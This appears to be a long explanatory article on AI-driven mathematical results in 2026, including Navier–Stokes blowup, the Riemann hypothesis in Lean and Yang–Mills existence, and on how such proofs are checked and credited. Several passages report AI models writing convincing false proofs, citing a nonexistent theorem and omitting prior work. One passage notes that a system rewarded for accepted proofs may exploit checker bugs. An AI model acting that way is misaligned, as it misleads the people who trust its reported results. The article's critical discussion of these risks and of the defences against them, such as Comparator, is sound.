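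A singularity, or "blowup", is a moment when the speed somewhere becomes infinite even though the flow started smooth. Friction works against this, and the problem is whether friction always prevents a blowup. The official statement by Charles Fefferman of Princeton allows four answers. In A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a box whose opposite sides are joined. In C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI proved C and D. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) points out that this did not settle the better-known question about flows without a force.

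By then, the direction of the answer was not very surprising. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's computer simulations of a fluid inside a cylinder pointed to a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. On the evening before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that specialists now widely expected a blowup with a smooth force to be possible.

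### A vortex that almost sustains itself

Any flow solves the equations if the force *f* is defined as whatever the other terms leave over, but a flow with infinite speeds usually needs an infinite force. The strategy in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is to design a flow whose terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that the force and all its derivatives stay finite.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. Fluid that moves towards the axis spins faster, as a skater does when pulling in their arms. It then flows out along the axis, upwards on one side of a dividing layer and downwards on the other, making room for more fluid to come in. Friction carries some of the spin back outwards, but not enough to stop the process.

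If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its length like τ^(1/2 − *h*), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. If *h* is 0.005 and the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the length by about 933, so the core gets slightly more slender, while the speed rises by a factor of about 1,072. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so it shrinks like τ^(1/2 − 3*h*), in this case by a factor of about 813. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy remains finite, as the official statement requires it to.

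Near the axis, this flow satisfies the equations to a good approximation. Far away, the fluid circles the axis and needs no outside force. The two flows don't fit together in the ring-shaped region between, the annulus. Holding the vortex together there would take an outside force that becomes infinite at the singular time.

OpenAI's construction makes the fluid supply that force itself. It adds small ripples, called pulses, each extending around a complete ring in the annulus. If the outward speed of a pulse varies around the ring as *a* cos φ and its extra rotational speed as *b* cos φ, each averages to zero, but their product averages to *ab*/2. The fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than average and the fluid moving inwards slightly slower, so the pulse steadily transports rotation outwards even though no fluid moves outwards on average. The pulses carry momentum along the axis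 in the same way. With the right strengths, this transport cancels the infinite part of the missing force.

Because the transport comes from a product, reversing a pulse leaves the transport unchanged, and strengthening the pulse only increases the transport in the same direction. Two families of pulses with different proportions of rotational and axial transport can therefore produce any mixture between those two proportions, but none outside them. If the transport from each family is drawn as an arrow, the possible mixtures fill the wedge between the two arrows. The vortex must be designed so that the transport it lacks always lies inside this wedge.

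The vortex must also make the pulses grow, because a force strong enough to create them at full size would defeat the purpose. An exponentially small outside force starts each pulse, which is then amplified by differences in speed within the vortex. The same differences gradually shorten the pulse's wavelength, which increases friction until the pulse dies away. OpenAI's vortex has a slight upward bias because, in the middle plane of a perfectly symmetric vortex, neither the rotation nor the flow along the axis would provide enough growth.

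The remaining errors are smaller but still infinite, so the proof adds further corrections, each improving on the last. The final force is smooth and acts only in a bounded region for a limited time, and the fluid starts at rest.

### Where the strategy came from

Many of the tools come from the theory of how swirling flows become unstable. OpenAI cites work on waves carried along by a background flow, a criterion for instability in rotating fluids, and exact formulas for waves in a viscous shear flow. The use of ripples to produce a prescribed average effect comes from convex integration, a technique that mathematicians had already applied to the Euler equations. All these tools belong to fluid dynamics or subjects close to it, and they are more closely related than those used for the unit distance problem, where class field theory was applied to plane geometry.

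Mathematicians had also shown that adding an outside force was a promising approach. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method for this in his 2021 dissertation, and he and his adviser, Córdoba, then used it on several fluid equations. Most groups were instead following Hou and Luo's combination of simulation and computer-assisted proof. Quanta Magazine describes Martínez-Zoroa's method as an infinite cascade of "layers", each of which is a harmless solution by itself. Tao (2026) explains that the large-scale flow amplifies a small, rapidly varying correction until the correction dominates, and the process then repeats at a finer scale.

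The weakness was that the force was not smooth enough. In the example described in OpenAI's paper on the Euler equations, the force had slightly less than one and a half derivatives by the usual count, whereas the Clay problem requires infinitely many. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu explain that for fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made the force smooth in space, and the remaining task was to make it smooth in time as well.

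Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian map with Claude, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University completed this programme with help from several models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for the porous medium, for the Boussinesq equations (which include buoyancy) and for the three-dimensional Euler equations. In June, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, had reported on new results that seemed to favour "a more human path forward", but by September human and AI work were hard to separate.

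Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This is clear for Alpöge and Buckmaster, and Buckmaster credits the pair with the basic idea. It is less clear for OpenAI's proof, whose historical introduction doesn't mention them. OpenAI's proof and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method both use a large flow to amplify small waves. But Tao notes that the small waves barely affect the large flow in the older method, while in OpenAI's proof their purpose is to affect it. OpenAI's vortex would also reach infinite speed without these waves, which only remove the need for an infinite force. The two methods therefore share an approach to the problem and one mechanism, but differ in the main step.

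### What OpenAI's staff did during the 88 hours

People were much more involved in the Navier–Stokes effort than in the work on #1196, which used a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned all the open Millennium problems to groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

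Staff also assigned easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations without any force, which surprised the company. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better version of the model.

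The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem. Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, compared with roughly $2,000 for finding the ten results of 1 August.

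OpenAI describes the later prompts as drawing on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the agents supplied the mathematical ideas, while people, and sometimes Codex, chose which problem deserved more effort, when to share a finding, and which findings were useful. Making those choices takes something close to what Gowers calls a "nose". The split between versions A–B and C–D of the problem also gave some agents a direction, though the official statement lists all four versions. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell how far the groups would have got on their own.

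It also matters whether the model had learned from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished drafts, which they had put into OpenAI's tools. Awan reports that OpenAI investigated and concluded that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system.

### Two ideas that survived simplification

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, were among the first to rework the proof. The second part of their initial exposition, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), lists OpenAI's manuscript at 166 pages. On 27 November, their *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gave a new version of the whole argument. It is a useful test of the original, because anything still needed in a simpler proof is more likely to be an idea than a by-product of how the agents worked.

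Lei and Ren keep two of OpenAI's ideas. One is the wedge of pulses, together with the condition that the vortex be unstable enough to amplify them. The other is a way to adjust the vortex in one place without changing it elsewhere. At each height, the effect of the inner flow on the regions further out depends on five integrals over the radius, including the total flow along the axis and the total of a quantity that determines the pressure. If a change to the flow preserves all five integrals and the pressure on the axis, its effects stop at the edge of the region that changed.

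Lei and Ren replace much of the rest of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI's outer flow only circles the axis, and joining it to the core took several stages. In the new proof, the outer flow also moves along the axis, and the two motions are balanced so that their contributions to one of the five integrals almost cancel. This removes three of the stages. Lei and Ren also build the background vortex exactly, where the original needed an infinite series of corrections, and they solve for many of the pulse corrections at once instead of one after another.

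The simplified proof also weakens the natural objection that the outside force might be the main cause of the blowup. For any positive number ε, however small, Lei and Ren obtain a blowup whose force never exceeds ε. They take a starting time just before the singularity, when the vortex is already spinning very fast, and enlarge the solution to ordinary size. Hardly any of the original force is left because it fades extremely quickly near the singular point, but the fluid no longer starts at rest.

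In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the force. Tao (2026) reported this on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, along with a human-readable proof by them and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Both results involved heavy use of AI. The unforced Navier–Stokes flow has a different form from OpenAI's. Lei and Ren describe it as "discretely self-similar", meaning that it repeats on smaller and smaller scales, each a fixed fraction of the one before. Older theorems had ruled out flows that keep exactly the same shape at every moment as they shrink, under reasonable conditions on their size. The speed in the new flow grows no faster than τ^(−1/2), the rate suggested by the scaling of the equations, while the speed in OpenAI's vortex grows slightly faster than that.

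Specialists were impressed by OpenAI's proof, but they mostly praised people for the ideas behind it. Fefferman was "thrilled" that someone had solved the problem and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, so the share it fully solved must be lower.

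Reporting how many problems were attempted was an improvement on the unit distance announcement and the ten results of August. But the figure is hard to compare with the success rates of AlphaProof Nexus or of the models tested on Bloom's 68 problems, because the mix of problems was different and "progress" can mean anything from a minor special case to most of a proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Those withdrawals reflect only what someone found within a day, so other manuscripts may also contain errors. About 45 per cent of the papers have computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. People will have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

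Two of the manuscripts are about the usual form of the Kakeya conjecture, not the modular arithmetic version that AlphaEvolve explored. In ordinary space, the lines in a Kakeya set are segments of length 1, and the set can have zero volume. Mathematicians therefore measure its size by its dimension, which can be a fraction. The conjecture is that a Kakeya set always has the same dimension as the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three-dimensional space in 2025, and Kakaes notes that Wang received a Fields Medal in July largely for that work. OpenAI's manuscripts prove the conjecture in four dimensions and a stronger, "maximal" form of it in three.

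Unlike AlphaEvolve's constructions, these theorems cover every Kakeya set. Their originality depends largely on how much of their proofs comes from Wang and Zahl.

### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium problem, the one on Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with its quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). A common approach is to define the theory on a grid of points and then let the spacing shrink to zero. Many quantities become infinite as the spacing shrinks, and a proof has to control them at every scale at once.

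OpenAI's proof establishes that the pure theory, without matter, exists. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. It requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. A committee of five outside experts accepted the existence proof that month, which is strong evidence that the result is right. In their report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the proof rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. This suggests that less of the strategy was new than readers of OpenAI's manuscript would have thought.

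### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

A square matrix is an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common tasks in computing. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* makes the work 8 times as large. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method also works on larger matrices if we repeatedly cut them into four blocks. Doubling *n* then makes the work only about 7 times as large, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work reduced it to about 2.37.

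In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices with exponent 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. Doubling *n* now multiplies the number of operations by about 4.76. On 24 November the company added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent checked in Lean. The October result gives an explicit method, while the November proof has to rule out every better one, including those nobody has thought of. Previously, no one had been able to show that the exponent was above 2. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, so the answer went against expert opinion, as it had for unit distances.

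### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which also appears in the exact weights for #1196. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the statement that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. This would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes differs from its expected value, according to the paper.

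A more concrete version uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, which GPT-5.4 Pro also used as the basis for its chain of divisors. The sum of Λ(*q*) for every *q* up to a limit *X* is close to *X*. For *X* = 10 it is log 2,520, or about 7.8, and for *X* = 100 it is about 94.0. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between this sum and *X* never grows much faster than √*X*.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which gives similar control over the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... It consisted only of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and reports that all of it passed his checks.

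The strategy goes back to Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation modulo a prime. One builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there are at most *D* solutions. To get a better bound, one makes the polynomial vanish *m* times at each solution, as (*x* − 3)⁵ vanishes five times at *x* = 3. There are then at most *D*/*m* solutions.

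It was long unclear how to transfer this to the ordinary whole numbers, because testing whether a polynomial vanishes several times at a point involves differentiating it, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude got the effect of repeated vanishing from a different subfield, the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A "theta lift" turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. The proof uses many lifts in a row, and each has the same effect as one more repetition of a zero. For the sum of Λ up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, or roughly a thousand when *X* is a million.

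By Alpöge's account, he and Claude had found a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new. He then steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the primes. From there Claude went far ahead of him and suggested a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof needs. The proof would therefore be joint work, in which Alpöge supplied the analogy and Claude supplied the technical work and at least one essential idea. This account is Alpöge's own, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

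Specialists could check the proof long before they could judge it. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to it in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code contains the proofs, but someone still has to turn them into an argument that a person can follow. A shortened proof appeared on 25 November, and Alpöge expects much greater simplifications.

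Tao announced the three results of 20 November on his blog in order of how well "digested" they were: the unforced Euler blowup, the unforced Navier–Stokes blowup and the Riemann hypothesis.

### Class groups and exotic spheres

Google DeepMind posted two papers on 2 December, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is about the classes of ideals that nearly blocked the unit distance construction. The classes of a number field form a group, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible group occurs. In the simplest setting, the more symmetries a group has, the rarer it is. For example, of the two possible groups with nine elements, one has 6 symmetries and the other has 48, so the first should occur eight times as often. A team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician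 Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. The result therefore isn't autonomous, and how many of the ideas were Pagano's depends on what his guidance contained.

Two days later, in six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two shapes match continuously if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and smoothly if this can also be done without creases. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. John Milnor showed in 1956 that the same claim is false in seven dimensions by constructing the first "exotic" spheres, but no method had settled it in four. Mathematicians had proposed many candidates for exotic four-dimensional spheres, and several turned out to be ordinary spheres. The model constructed exotic ones and proved the main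 result in Lean.

### Proofs, constructions and Gowers's test

The autumn's results are more evenly divided between constructions and general proofs than the famous ones Gowers discussed in August:

| Result | Kind | What most specialists had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | Construction | Blowup, in recent years |
| Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions | Proof | True |
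| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Construction | That the theory exists |
| Matrix multiplication in about *n*^(9/4) steps | Construction | An even faster method |
| No faster matrix multiplication | Proof | The opposite |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proof | True |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Proof | True |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Construction | No consensus |

Some of these labels are debatable. Constructing Yang–Mills theory means proving that something exists, but the object is so intricate that Gowers might hesitate to call it an example. The Navier–Stokes vortex is an example in his sense, though apparently of the kind he thought difficult for models, in which the attempted proof determines what the object must be. The shape of the vortex depends on what the pulses can cancel. The agents may still have found it by trying a very large number of alternatives.

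His test required a method as surprising as the cap-set proof's, yet natural in hindsight. The exponent 9/4 surprised most people, who had expected 2, but a surprising answer isn't enough. The expert committee's acceptance of the Yang–Mills proof isn't enough either, because the committee judged whether the proof was correct, not whether its method was surprising or natural.

The published judgements suggest that the Navier–Stokes work is a smaller achievement than the test requires. Lei and Ren found two ideas worth keeping, more than a routine combination of known tools would have produced. But the tools came from neighbouring subjects, and Fefferman gave the most credit to two people who had been using forced flows for years.

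The work on the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest case for being a new strategy. It uses long chains of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros, which would be a new method if the idea holds up as Alpöge describes it, and it connects distant subfields. So far, only Alpöge has called it both astonishing and natural. Someone still has to write out the parts that Rubinstein's guide takes as hypotheses before other mathematicians can use the chain of lifts on their own problems, as they did with the cap-set method.

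## Checking, credit and human understanding

The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis are an extreme case of a problem Castelvecchi described in May. Models were already writing proofs faster than people could check them, and some mathematicians worried that people would learn little even from the correct ones. Experts who commented on the unit distance proof that same week also complained that the model's paper had left out earlier work it should have cited.

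### Proofs that look right

Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that a model can produce "something that looks pretty convincing" and that finding the mistake takes a lot of time. She said journal editors had horror stories about AI-written submissions. When people write a wrong proof, the text often becomes vague where they were unsure, but a model has learned the style of published proofs and can write a false step as fluently as a true one. In First Proof, for example, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent theorem, and a reader had to open the cited paper to find out.

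In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood predicts that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

One response is to have models check proofs too. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto routinely gave ChatGPT's solutions back to it, asked it to find errors, and had it try again until it reported none. Many mathematicians now do the same with their own writing. But Castelvecchi reported that models miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

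When problems are hard, most of the proofs that a good checker accepts can still be wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's attempts are right, and that the checker accepts every correct proof and catches nine out of ten wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong. Similarly, most of the answers that Aletheia's verifier approved in its run on the Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed. Trying again until the checker accepts a proof doesn't improve the proportion, because each new attempt may be another wrong proof that the checker misses. The same checker is much more useful to a mathematician whose drafts are usually right. If nine in ten drafts are correct, only about 1 per cent of those it accepts are wrong.

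### Viazovska's theorem in Lean

The researchers Castelvecchi spoke to considered it safer to translate a proof into Lean, where a persuasive style makes no difference. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that every proof must pass a check by a small program called the kernel, and that other programs can check it independently. Lean can also catch human mistakes. Tao found a subtle gap in one of his own papers when he put an argument from it into Lean, according to *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026).

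Castelvecchi's main example was Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which won her a Fields Medal. The problem is to fit equal balls together as densely as possible. In 2016 Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the densest arrangement centres the balls on the points of a lattice called E₈, so that they fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 per cent.

Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe how they translated this. They first had to define everything in the theorem. In their Lean code, a packing is a set of centres together with a positive number, the separation, and a guarantee that any two centres are at least that far apart. The radius of each ball is half the separation, so the balls can't overlap. The density is the share of a very large ball that the packing covers, in the limit as the large ball grows.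 The sphere packing constant is the upper limit of the densities of all possible packings. After these definitions, the theorem takes one line:

`SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`

The proof uses a result from 2003 by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which turns a question about all packings into a search for one function. Take a smooth, rapidly fading function *f* that isn't zero everywhere, and let *f̂* be its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a combination of waves. If *f* is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and *f̂* is never negative, then no packing has a density above

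*f*(0)/*f̂*(0) × the volume of a ball of radius ½.

This limit equals the density of the E₈ packing only if the ratio *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) is exactly 16. Viazovska constructed a function with this ratio.

Much of the translation consists of spelling out steps that mathematicians take for granted on paper. Viazovska defined her function by integrals along paths in the complex plane, and she didn't specify the paths because different choices give the same answer. Lean's library, Mathlib, had the relevant theorem only for rectangles, so the team had to choose paths made of horizontal and vertical pieces.

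Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Viazovska started the project in March 2024 with a "blueprint", a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language. Volunteers later joined them. Lean checks each contribution, so people who have never met can work on separate parts. De Moura said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that this is what mathematicians love most about Lean. The project had about 20,000 lines of code before Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., completed the proof in five days in February 2026. Gauss's work brought the total to 80,000 lines, and a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found it interesting that generating the proof was easier than tidying it. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved simple facts such as 4 = 2 + 2.

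The team had not asked for this. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts that Math, Inc. had worked with the project in November 2025, then went silent and finished the proof in secret. Avigad calls the result on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand her work better and to build a library others could use. Math, Inc. agreed to credit the team and to help improve the code, and Avigad was cautiously optimistic in March. By October the team had given up on the AI-generated code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting again was less trouble than cleaning it up, though the new version also relied heavily on AI.

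### From "a handful" to hundreds

In May, Thang Luong told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". Lean lacked the definitions that most research needs, and volunteers were adding them slowly. In the First Proof trial in February, only one answer came with a Lean check.

This changed within months. By the end of June, Boris Alexeev had used ChatGPT to write a complete Lean proof of the unit distance counterexample, including parts of class field theory that had seemed far out of reach a year earlier. All ten of OpenAI's results of 1 August had Lean proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts of 6 October came with some Lean code. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own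 papers.

The 45 per cent figure needs some qualification, because for about 38 of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. That still leaves about 250 theorems, or roughly a third of the release if each belongs to a separate paper.

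### Proving the right statement

When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. The correct version must also require *a* and *b* to be positive.

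An expert would notice this mistake in two lines of code, but the definitions behind modern theorems can be thousands of lines long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The start-up Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false.

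This weakness affected OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The expert committee describes comparing the Lean definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians use in two statements, both called *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Similarly, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof from December covers one exotic sphere, while the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many.

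Some checks guard against deliberate tricks. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may learn to exploit a bug. Comparator, a Lean package, takes the agreed statement and the proof in separate files. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and it can also check the proof with a second kernel. Lean's own kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through.

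Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. According to Xena, there is no reason to expect the remaining checks on OpenAI's October papers to fail, but people have not yet done them systematically.

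### Uncited work and independent discovery

A Lean proof doesn't record where an idea came from. Wood objected that the model's unit distance paper left out closely related earlier work. If a person had written it, she says, colleagues would have assumed that the author found the ideas without knowing that work, because mathematicians are expected to cite whatever influenced them. But ChatGPT is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work", so that assumption no longer makes sense.

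Whether a person found a proof independently usually depends on what they had read or heard. Most published mathematics may be in a model's training data, but that doesn't show that a particular paper influenced a particular proof. Training on a paper slightly changes a huge number of the model's internal values, and there is no simple record of which papers contributed to an answer. In principle, a company could retrain the model without the paper and see whether it still finds the proof. This would be very expensive, and the paper's ideas might still reach the model through surveys and later articles.

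Sometimes it is obvious which work an AI model drew on. In First Proof, several systems followed Richard Schwartz's published argument so closely that they reused his labels. The sources of the unit distance proof are less clear, since the model combined known tools for a new purpose. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows that it used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. He asks whether the three had expected an AI company to use their work for headline results, possibly with large financial consequences. He also wonders whether mathematicians who post papers online for free want them to be free for AI as well.

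OpenAI could have cited the earlier work without settling whether the model had used it. Citations also help readers see what is new in a proof, even if the discovery was independent. Wood adds that people will soon write many papers with ideas suggested by AI, and that mathematicians need a common practice for crediting those ideas too.

The ten results of 1 August drew similar complaints. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the proofs, which did not cite them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, approves of OpenAI's refusal to claim human authorship for the model's work. But he objects that the manuscript names none of the people who helped to prepare it, so readers have no co-author to write to.

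In September the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised questions about authorship and credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, which lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges work by both mathematicians and models. The following month, OpenAI announced procedures for citations and revisions in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and promised better citations in future releases.

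On 25 November the Yang–Mills committee found that the earlier work OpenAI's construction relies on "is not properly credited". The committee didn't say in its statement that day whose work this was. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly since; the October promise came before the finding.

Douglas and colleagues had also faced criticism for withholding OpenAI's material while they examined it. They argued that the missing credit and the weak formal theorem showed why a short delay is useful. But they decided that physicists as a whole should set any such policy, and released the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

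### The argument about understanding

Jeremy Avigad told Castelvecchi that the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena and that "we need to be in the loop" for that. An AI that only reports that a theorem is true would not provide that understanding. In his March essay, though, Avigad hopes AI will help people do the kind of mathematics they love, only better. He also asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

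Other mathematicians also emphasized understanding. Michael Harris co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), he writes that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze praised the declaration in comments published by the University of Edinburgh. He compares mathematical ideas to children who need years of care, and he works on his own without AI.

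On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement. Hu and Yu (2026) report in *菲尔兹奖得主质疑AI“剧透”数学的背后* that the signatories, including Tao and Yu Deng, accused AI companies of harming mathematics by using its hard problems as benchmarks. The medallists wrote that years of training are meant to develop understanding and the ability to find new questions and ideas, as well as to produce answers. They also said that AI could strengthen and speed up real mathematical research.

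Tao compared the damage to "spoilers". He argued that mathematicians don't urgently need the answers to most of the problems they pose, and that their field advances as they work towards those answers. If AI supplies an answer too early, people may never develop what they would have needed to find it themselves. Wang Chuanbiao, a data scientist at the Communication University of China, gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. He considered the methods and tools that people developed over more than 350 years more valuable than the result.

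The comparison is strongest for problems like Fermat's, where the search led to new theory. It is weaker for the unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. Thomas Bloom thinks most people who worked on that problem were trying to prove the conjecture. The counterexample may have taken away their chance to find it themselves, but it also spared them from looking for an impossible proof. Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught us something new about the problem, and for this one his answer is a qualified yes.

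The proof of #1196 better supports the other side. Within weeks, people had used its chain of divisors to prove several other results. The answer might have spoiled Jared Duker Lichtman's plan for the problem, but the method gave specialists, including Lichtman, new questions to work on. It helped that the argument was short enough to explain in a few pages and that experts wanted to rewrite it.

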